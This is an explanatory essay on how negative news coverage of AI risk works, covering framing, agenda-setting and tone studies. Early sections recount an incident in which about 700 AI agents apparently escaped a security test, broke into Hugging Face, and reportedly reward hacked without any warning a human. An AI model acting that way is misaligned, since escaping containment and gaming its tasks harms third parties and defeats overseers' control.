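# Negative media coverage of AI risk: what it does for advocates and for journalists

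## What "negative" coverage means and who disagrees about it

Negative media coverage of AI risk is journalism that presents artificial intelligence, or the companies and people around it, mainly in terms of danger, harm or wrongdoing. It includes reports of accidents and misuse, investigations of AI companies, interviews with researchers who fear human extinction, and hostile articles about those researchers. AI-safety advocates (people and groups who seek public or political action to reduce severe risks from advanced AI) have an interest in such coverage because voters and legislators will not act on a danger they never hear about. Journalists have an interest too, because frightening stories can win readers and make reputations. People disagree about whether negative coverage advances the advocates' aims, and whether it advances the journalist's standing, meaning their reputation and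 career position with editors, peers, sources and audience.

### One break-in, told five ways

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person involved at each step) escaped the closed environment of an OpenAI security test. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed the incident.

Some coverage presents the machine as the thing to fear. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, told readers of Scientific American that an agent had freed itself from confinement and run amok, and CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, asked why such swarms were giving technology experts nightmares. The Romanian newspaper Libertatea focused on the company instead. Its *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul* ("the story of the 12 days in which OpenAI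 lost control") dwells on the warning signs that OpenAI missed. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column on the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie, rejects the idea of a malign intelligence. It blames dreadful IT security and says the agents were only imitating hacker games, though it still calls the affair "extremely bad". *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, uses numbers to tell a moral tale. It reports that about 700 agents did what would have been multiple felonies if they were human, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, three considered warning a human, and none did.

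All five are negative and agree on the outline of what happened. But a reader who saw only Cameron's version might want limits on capable models, a reader of Libertatea might want inspectors inside OpenAI, and a reader of the TechCentral.ie column might want the servers fixed.

### Framing

Communication scholars call this framing. Most later work cites the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Entman wrote that frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. One sentence can do several of these, and a text need not do all four. Libertatea's account does all four. It presents an undetected intrusion as the problem, missed alarms as the cause, a company as at fault, and the monitoring that OpenAI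 has since promised as the remedy. What a writer leaves out matters as much, because readers who never see a rival explanation have little to compare with the one they were given.

Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between a sure result and a gamble. The sure result was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as 200 people saved, but by 22% when it was described as 400 people dead, which is the same result.

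A news story is unlikely to produce swings of that size. Nobody has prior views about an imaginary disease, but most people come to an article about AI with views shaped by their jobs, their use of chatbots and films such as *The Terminator*. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Readers also encounter competing frames, whose effects the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have studied. Their "loudness hypothesis" is that the frame that appears more often will tend to shape opinion. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) applies this hypothesis to AI, focusing on two frames. "Social progress" presents a technology as a solution to problems, and "Pandora's box" presents it as something whose effects run out of control. In coverage from March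 to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, "social progress" was more common, at 55% against 33%.

The same frame can also be used to support different sides. Brewer and colleagues give the example of an accountability frame, which concerns who controls AI and who answers for it. In 2020, journalists used it in a case for funding AI research for national security and in another for banning government use of facial recognition.

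### Three targets

Entman criticized researchers who add up the positive and negative statements in news coverage and treat the total as its meaning. This method is especially damaging for coverage of AI because it counts together attacks on the technology, on the companies and on the people who warn about its risks.

Coverage that makes AI look dangerous helps advocates most directly, because it supports their central claim that AI is hazardous.

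Coverage that makes AI companies look bad can help or hurt advocates. Someone who learns that OpenAI overlooked an intrusion for most of two weeks has a reason to want outside oversight, which most advocates also want. But learning that AI companies exaggerate to raise money gives people a reason to ignore the next warning, because many of the loudest warnings come from inside those companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within a year. O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that such apocalyptic ideas help the sector attract investment. Readers who accept his argument will find both Anthropic and the warning less credible.

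Some negative coverage targets the person raising the concerns. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", which set off a wave of stories. Within days Townhall, a conservative American site, published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), which questioned how long he had worked at Anthropic, how he had landed an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, and who had paid for a scholarship he once held. The site hinted that he had coordinated with advocacy groups. Asked on television whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon said "Not at all". Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved his claims. Someone simply counting negative stories would group this article with the CBS News story as bad press for AI.

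### Attention without agreement

Even an attack on Coxon might serve his cause by keeping the subject in the news. That hope rests on the theory of agenda-setting, which holds that the amount of coverage affects which issues people think are important.

The founding study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), was small. It drew on interviews with 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. McCombs and Shaw asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying, then sorted the answers and the coverage from nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts into 15 categories. The correlation between the emphasis that major news items gave to the main issues and the voters' own judgments of importance was +0.967, where +1 would be a perfect match. Among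 voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own candidate in 18 of 24 comparisons.

McCombs and Shaw said that their correlations do not prove the effect. They compared a town's voters as a group with a body of news and did not match individual voters to what they read. A correlation also does not show whether voters follow the news or editors follow voters, although McCombs and Shaw pointed out that none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill, which makes it harder to argue that editors were following these particular readers. Researchers have since run hundreds of further studies, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. A stronger claim is that the volume of coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear of a technology. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* credits George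 Gaskell of the London School of Economics with showing this in a 1999 paper, but it is a jokey column and weak authority for the claim.

Agenda-setting offers advocates limited benefits. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". A person who reads ten articles mocking Coxon may well come to see AI as an important issue and still regard him as a crank.

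### Tone and accuracy

Critics of "doom" coverage often confuse whether a story is frightening with whether it is true. Cameron's July story was alarming, but it understated the number of agents in the attack. It described one, and detailed reports a month later put the number at about 700. The word "rogue" is misleading in a different way, because a reader who pictures a rebellion will be roughly right about the scale of the attack but wrong about its cause. According to Libertatea, the agents had nearly impossible tasks and were reward hacking, a common fault in which a system looks for a way to pass its test without doing the task properly.

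Reassuring predictions can be wrong too. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone within two years.

Alarmism is negative framing that goes beyond the evidence, so anyone who alleges it has to show that the coverage did so. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, makes a strong version of the charge, claiming that the press spent weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Any outlet that printed that as fact was wrong. But much of the September coverage reported that certain researchers believed extinction was possible, and such a report can be accurate even if there is little evidence for the belief.

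Even reports of what people believe can be inaccurate. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay by the science writer Philip Ball, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade. The Irish Times' thoroughly sceptical article *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the same figure with a deadline of 2030. The newspaper seems to have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's separate remark that AI developers believe their work could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

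It is harder to say whether the 10% is alarmist. The Irish Times compares two earlier forecasts. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 people with strong forecasting records and other experts gave 0.38% for extinction by the end of this century. The questions differ in date and severity, so part of the gap is not disagreement. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who thinks the lower figures are probably closer to the truth, takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless". If she is right, nobody can show that a 10% headline is true or false, but one can still check whether the journalist told readers how much the estimates vary.

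### When advocates and journalists gain separately

An article can do well for its writer and badly for the advocates, or the reverse, and there are examples of every combination.

Advocates and journalists both seem to have gained from *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Ian Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times. It put the advocates' case to readers who matter to them, and Hogarth said it was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt in Freethink, cites the essay critically.

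On 9 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god." The interview gave the warning an excellent platform but reflected less well on Derbyshire. Ball cited her reply as an example of credulity, and Jones made fun of interviewers who did "that Owen Wilson 'wow' thing".

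The journalist Parker Thayer gained at the advocates' expense when he argued that Coxon's resignation started an orchestrated campaign. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), a fiercely partisan article, called his analysis "brilliant" and the campaign a "putsch". Thayer's standing presumably rose among PJ Media's readers, but perhaps not among anyone else.

The 2023 headline "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" seems to have helped neither advocates nor journalists. Advocates can't use it to get a hearing from legislators, and few reporters would present it as an example of their best work.

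Nobody has measured how these four affected anyone's cause or career. They show that one kind of benefit can occur without the other, but not how often.

### The main positions

Advocates disagree about how to talk about AI risk. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the danger stated in full, and called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other campaigners would start with harms that are already present or close at hand. Pull the Plug, the British campaign that published Jones's article, points to everyday harms such as copyright theft, and Jones worries that inflated talk of extinction leaves people unsure what to believe. Others would pair every warning with a workable response, because they think fear alone keeps people from acting.

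Some critics outside the advocates' camp see a media panic. Weiss-Blatt traces the doom stories to two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, and their wealthy donors, and asks reporters to say who is issuing the warnings and who funds them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI at the end of a line of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilization is still here. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone alive to compile such a list would find only failed predictions of extinction. Palladium grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately.

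Other critics think the press repeats what the industry tells it. Bode writes that technology companies talked journalists into the doomsday story. Jones calls the method "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the product's power. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat people inside the industry as the experts, whether they predict paradise or ruin, and ignore critics outside it or confine them to the role of sceptic.

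Both sets of critics think journalists are too credulous and should look harder at where a warning comes from, but they disagree about who is spreading the warnings. Weiss-Blatt attributes them to doomsayers trying to stop the people who build AI, while Bode thinks the builders spread them as advertising. Coxon doesn't fit Bode's account well, because he resigned and called two AI companies irresponsible, which seems unlikely to promote them. Hubinger gave his estimate while working at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's account.

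## How negative news coverage of AI is

Weiss-Blatt and Bode disagree about who spreads the doom stories, but both assume that the press is full of them. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt complains that the "AI panic", as she calls it, has spread from the tabloids to respectable newspapers. She found a British front page about psycho killer chatbots funny, but was less amused by a New York Times essay headed "If we don't master AI, it will master us". In Freethink she describes the media of 2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios" and cites a TIME cover from that June, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I lit up.

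Researchers who have counted articles mostly report milder coverage. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, coverage leaned towards AI's benefits. Warnings then became much more common, but only a small share of them remained about extinction. The most recent detailed count ends in October 2024, nearly two years before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

### Three ways to measure tone

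*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) includes the example sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" A researcher could measure the sentence's tone by human coding, sentiment scoring or frame detection.

In human coding, people read a text and choose a category from a written guide. In the guide that Ryazanov and colleagues used, a sentence is negative if it presents AI as a source of danger, positive if it presents AI as countering a danger, and neutral if it has no clearly identifiable risk or if risks and benefits balance. Most coders would probably call the artists' sentence negative, but a strict coder could choose neutral because the sentence doesn't specify what the artists fear. Because of cases like this, researchers usually have two people code the same sample and report how often the two agree.

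Sentiment scoring uses software to make the judgment. The simplest kind looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words and adds up the scores. The artists' sentence would probably come out negative here too, because "warning" would count as negative and the other words would add little. This method is fast but crude. "AI helps doctors find deadly cancers" could score even worse, because it contains two grim words and a word list can't capture that AI is helping the doctors.

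Frame detection identifies the kind of situation that a sentence describes. The word "frame" here comes from linguistics, where its meaning is narrower than Entman's. The software labels the artists' sentence as a *Warning*, with "artists" as the speaker and the use of AI-generated images as the topic. A researcher can then see who is warning about what, which a sentiment score leaves out. The label doesn't show whether the rest of the article supports the artists or mocks them.

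The same articles can look gentle or grim depending on the threshold for calling one negative, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of method. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Only 15% of the articles mentioned costs and no benefits, but costs were more prominent than benefits in 37%, and at least 64% mentioned some cost.

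### Before ChatGPT

Those articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of them, and costs were more prominent in 37%.

That is in line with earlier research, including Brewer and colleagues' finding that "social progress" was a more common frame than "Pandora's box" in 2020. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, an overview from a German research institute, describes the coverage in earlier studies as generally optimistic and focused on benefits. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed much of the same literature and reached the same conclusion, though they noted some exceptions and a slight drift towards the negative over time. They also criticized six of the most comprehensive studies for relying mainly on the New York Times, a single newspaper that many people never read.

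The 2021–22 result also depends heavily on one newspaper, this time the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Of the Journal's articles, 58% emphasized benefits and 27% emphasized costs. At the New York Times, 43% emphasized costs and 38% benefits, and at the Washington Post, 50% emphasized costs and 29% benefits. In those two papers combined, costs led by 46% to 34%, the reverse of the overall finding. How negative AI coverage looks can therefore depend on how much business news a researcher includes.

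The tone of coverage also varies with whom reporters quote. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasized benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of which emphasized costs. This doesn't show that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and a reporter investigating a scandal will call the company's critics.

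For AI-safety advocates, the kind of criticism matters more than the amount. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. About a quarter raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight, and a similar share raised bias and inequality. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. An article that says an AI system works poorly is negative, but it gives readers a reason to doubt that such a system could ever be dangerous.

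Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they defined as grandiose expectations combined with rising media attention. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor laments about broken ones, but laments were more common than promises. One New York Times article presented IBM's Watson, once a celebrated AI system, as a lesson in hubris. The three newspapers were cautious about AI in the year before ChatGPT, mainly because they thought it had been oversold.

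### After ChatGPT

The best evidence that coverage then became more negative comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. Software labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers drew up a list of frames that involve danger, such as deception, weapons and crime.

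The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that rise may only reflect an increase in the average number of AI mentions per article, from 8.8 to 11.8, which gave each article more chances to include a danger frame. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which extra mentions alone wouldn't cause, and the *Warning* frame's share tripled.

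A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger. For example, "AI catches fraudsters" is partly about crime. So two people coded 200 of these sentences from each period by hand. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before ChatGPT and 64% of those from after. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The coders agreed on a little over three-quarters of the sentences, which isn't especially high, but each found that the share had roughly doubled.

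Much of this increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, which ChatGPT had made easier. Sentences that refer to "the dangers of AI" without saying what they are, or that describe a threat too broad to define, also contributed. They rose from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. They are probably the closest thing in the data to what Weiss-Blatt means by panic, although the category isn't limited to extinction.

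The mix of outlets also changed between the two periods. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles and 3.5% of those on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories, came from the first six months. The five Indian sites had also published very little about AI before ChatGPT. The later coverage may be more negative partly because different outlets were covering AI, and not only because the same outlets had become more negative.

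The volume of coverage changed far more than its tone. The sites in the sample published an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 a month afterwards. Given the shares above, this implies that articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Roughly four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if the share had stayed at 37.7%. The researchers found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth could be smaller. Still, a reader who felt surrounded by frightening AI stories in the spring of 2023 was right, and would have felt much the same if the average article's tone had not changed.

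Benefits may have remained the larger theme throughout. Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint arguing that positive coverage still dominated after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't contradict the rise in danger frames, because Ryazanov's team measured how often danger came up without weighing it against the benefits the same articles reported.

Their sample also excluded newspapers that charge for access, such as the New York Times. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. All three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães and Smit found a recurring message that AI's impact is unavoidable and its direction uncertain,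 but they did not conclude that the newspapers were either cheerleaders or doomsayers.

Magalhães thinks this message serves the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to how companies develop and release AI. His complaint shows a limit of measuring tone. A newspaper can compare AI to the atom bomb, which any coder would mark as negative, and still leave readers thinking nobody can stop AI. Such coverage is of little use to advocates who want people to demand a pause.

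### Extinction and other risks

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to measuring how much coverage concerns existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that reported a harm or risk and summarize each one.

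This left 16,312 articles, or 38% of the total. An article could fall into several risk categories. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too heavily on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and content-safety risks, such as child abuse material, in 8.3%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%.

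The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that reported something bad. The share of all 42,853 AI articles is a little under 3%. Even that may overstate how many were about extinction, because the existential category also includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, which may not end in extinction.

The figures are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 1,060 summaries, they judged about 15% of the model's labels plainly wrong. They reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases humans had marked. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from collecting nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. But the errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in the same direction, for the true figure to be a majority rather than 7%.

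Existential risk appeared somewhat more often in Europe and the Middle East, in about 9% of the articles that reported a harm, and least often in Africa. Across all the countries, it appeared in 9.1% of such articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones.

### Left and right in the United States

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at American politics. It covers the same period in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses different risk categories, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and none is specific to existential risk. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that don't work. That whole category appeared in 20% of the American articles.

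The researchers grouped US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles in the left and right groups that reported each kind of risk. It omits outlets nearer the centre, which published most of the articles.

| Risk | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
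| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones did. Many of their articles concerned bias against conservatives, or the images in which Google's Gemini showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a heavily pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Outlets that agree AI is biased can therefore want opposite remedies.

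Outlets were similarly split over safety. Left-leaning outlets tended to present AI as unreliable, with guardrails that were easy to break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI powerful enough to cause mass harm or wipe out humanity. This is a little surprising because the most pointed attacks on Coxon came from conservative sites, although two years after the sample ended. The right-leaning group is also small, at roughly 460 of the 7,893 American articles (5.8%).

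### More incidents, but not a bigger share

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks reports of AI-related harm in the world's news through its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor is the only count that extends past September 2026, and by November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

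The number of harmful AI events in the news can rise while their share falls, because AI news as a whole has grown so much. If 30 out of 1,000 AI events in the news involve harm one day, and 45 out of 2,000 do a year later, the number has risen by half but the share has fallen from 3% to 2.25%. An OECD conference presentation on the same monitor described the share as stable rather than falling. Either way, the increase in stories about harm doesn't show that AI news has become more negative.

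The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor counts incidents and hazards. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related events, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. An event is an incident if AI led to actual harm, and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. The system examines about 1,000 AI events on an average day. The OECD says in one place that around 10 of these are incidents or hazards and in another that around 30 are, so roughly 1% to 3% of AI events qualify.

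The definition covers many events that nobody would call doom. On 9 and 10 November 2026, the monitor's entries included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he got back. Each event also counts roughly once however many outlets cover it, so a break-in that leads the news worldwide can carry the same weight as a shopping scam in Serbia. The monitor is therefore a better measure of how many bad things reporters find than of how much the public reads about each of them.

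The trend also differs by subject. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of coverage, while others have declined or risen and then fallen. TIME reported in January 2026 that the AI Incident Database, another count built from news reports, showed a similarly uneven rise.

### How much of the "AI panic" the counts support

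Weiss-Blatt is right that frightening stories about AI multiplied in 2023. Warnings and vague talk of danger both became more frequent. Her point about prestige outlets also has some support. Magalhães and Smit found existential comparisons in three leading newspapers on three continents, though their analysis doesn't show how often such comparisons appeared.

"Flooded" is harder to defend if it means that most of the coverage was about doomsday scenarios. Weiss-Blatt extended the claim to the following year in a newsletter post titled "2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash". Yet the 27-country sample includes most of 2024, and existential risk appears in about 3% of its AI articles. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also reads the research as showing coverage that is "anything but dominated by negative angles and critical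 voices", though it acknowledges that some outlets follow the old rule "if it bleeds, it leads".

Even the pictures in AI coverage are tamer than the robot stereotype. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images that six German print outlets ran with AI articles in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that people were the dominant subject.

Weiss-Blatt could fairly reply that the 7.2% figure is an average over 34 months, which would hide a two-month surge. She complains most about the late spring and summer of 2023, and the Ryazanov sample ends on 31 May 2023, just before the TIME cover. She could also fairly say that counting articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a passing remark in a business story, though far more people notice the cover. A month-by-month count weighted by readership would test both points.

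According to the Reuters Institute, she also argues that talk of extinction diverts attention from present problems such as discrimination and AI's use of energy and water. Articles about rights and discrimination outnumbered those about existential risk by more than four to one in the 27-country sample, which gives little support to her claim about discrimination. Environmental harm, at 1.9%, got less coverage than extinction. That is consistent with her argument, but it doesn't show that extinction stories displaced environmental ones.

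Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, criticizes a documentary for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, as though their views deserved equal weight. She objects here to the balance itself, not to the amount of negative coverage, and a coder rating its tone could mark the film as perfectly balanced. Whether she is right depends on how good Yudkowsky's arguments are, which no measure of tone can determine.

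None of the content analyses can be used to tell whether her description fits the autumn of 2026 better than it fits 2023. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded for tone end in June 2022, although the study came out in 2026 and counts AI articles up to 2024. Ryazanov's sample ends in May 2023, Magalhães and Smit's in September 2023, and both of Allaham's in October 2024. The OECD's monitor is still running, but it would record weeks of headlines about Coxon as a few entries at most. Extinction may well have taken up much more than 3% of AI news that September, after Coxon's resignation and Hinton's Newsnight interview.

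## What journalists gain from alarming or critical stories

After Jacob Coxon resigned, Wired ran a story in which he called the present moment "crunch time for humanity", and another on why so many AI researchers think AI could kill everyone. Science and Culture Today, a commentary site, listed both as examples of the technology press spreading a convenient panic, and added that "all this drama inflates the apparent importance of tech media".

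The site gave no evidence for the charge. Journalists depend on readers, on the respect of other journalists and on people who will talk to them. Negative stories seem to attract slightly more readers, and they can win prizes if the reporter has proof of wrongdoing. But companies may stop talking to a reporter who writes them, which gives some journalists a reason to be friendly.

### Readers

Journalists who say that fear sells usually cite traffic figures, and Freethink collected several. In February 2023 the New York Times published Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for trying to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called the article one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Steve Rose of the Guardian said that his paper's article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on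 the best cases.

These are successes that people chose to mention, and writers whose frightening articles attracted little attention have less reason to talk about them. The Guardian's two articles also differed in more than mood. The grim one's headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky on everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second, which probably attracts more attention than most cheerful headlines could.

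Upworthy, a website that grew very fast in the early 2010s by testing headlines on its visitors, provides a much better test. Its editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story, picked the most promising ones, and showed each visitor one of those at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on the records of 22,743 of these experiments, run from January 2013 to April 2015. It analyzes the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same story, which together drew about 2.8 million clicks, and uses a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline.

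One experiment tested headlines for a spoof about attitudes to immigrants. A headline containing "fake" and "ridiculous" drew clicks from 0.65% of the people who saw it, compared with 0.41% for one containing "favorite" and "laughed". Those two headlines differ in many other ways, so seeing a pattern takes thousands of comparisons. Across all of them, each additional negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

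The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline. That would be a welcome gain for an editor who picks headlines all day, but it would hardly matter to a reporter deciding whether to spend a month investigating an AI company.

The results on fear suggest that doom stories may not be an easy way to get clicks. Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear to attract readers, but found that they put readers off slightly. Words associated with sadness attracted clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The most common negative words in the data were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", so the study is better evidence for the appeal of a headline about a chatbot's awful advice than for the appeal of one about the end of the world.

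Fear might still help an article spread. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, where they have an image to maintain, and that earlier research links fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern its title describes, and its introduction notes that such a pattern would give journalists an incentive to write more negatively.

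The Upworthy data have other limits. The site specialized in clickbait, none of its topic groups was about AI, and its headlines became less effective at attracting clicks over the years, probably because readers got used to the style. Upworthy also randomized whole headlines rather than adding a single negative word and keeping everything else the same, so the 2.3% is a statistical estimate of a negative word's effect.

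Even a perfect version of the Upworthy experiment would not measure a reporter's standing. People click before reading, often without knowing who wrote the article, and may think less of the writer by the end. The clicks also benefit the website directly, while the reporter benefits only if editors base promotions or good assignments on traffic, which Upworthy's data can't show.

Subscriptions are a little better as a sign of an outlet's standing, because people pay for an outlet they expect to keep valuing. Greenwell (2026) writes in *No Fanboys Need Apply* that Wired's insistence on holding technology companies to account has made it very unpopular with many people in the industry and more popular than ever with everyone else. She cites a New York Times report that Wired gained more than 200,000 subscribers in a year. But Wired had also expanded its politics staff and published a run of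 scoops about Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government. Some of the new subscribers probably came for those scoops, and nobody knows how many Wired would have gained if its coverage had been gentler.

The best support for the charge in Science and Culture Today comes from NPR, the American public radio network. Brett Neely, who edits NPR's AI coverage, told Joel Rose in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting*, broadcast in October 2026, that interest had grown a lot among listeners and NPR's own news programmes after Coxon's resignation. A frightening event does make an AI reporter more important within the newsroom, but the event alone may have been enough to raise that interest. Neely said that the event had changed the pace of the work but not, he thought, how NPR covered AI, and one of his desk's first responses was a basic explanation of which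 fears were hyperbole.

### Prizes and the watchdog ideal

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described journalism as a field, meaning a small social world with its own rankings and rewards. Journalists seek both success with the public, measured by sales and ratings, and the respect of other journalists, who may value quite different work.

Some of that respect is a good position in the paper. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a psychology review, summarizes research showing that editors tend to put events on the front page when they are very negative, large and unexpected. Unlike a routine improvement in medical software, an AI agent breaking into another company easily meets all three conditions.

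Reporters also gain respect when they act as watchdogs and find out what powerful people would prefer to hide. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". He thought such a story could be interesting and important but missed one of the main purposes of news.

Prizes show the same preference. In May 2026 the Pulitzer board revived its award for beat reporting, last given in 2006, and gave it to Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters. They had revealed that Meta exposed its users to scams, banned products and manipulation by AI chatbots (Poynter, 2026). *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* (Ax, 2026) reports that the users included children and that the reporters relied on unpublished internal documents and new ways of testing Meta's platforms. Reuters won a second Pulitzer that day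 for its reporting on President Trump. The agency's editor-in-chief praised its winning work as journalism that "holds powerful institutions to account" (The Baron, *Reuters wins two Pulitzers in awards dominated by Trump*, 2026).

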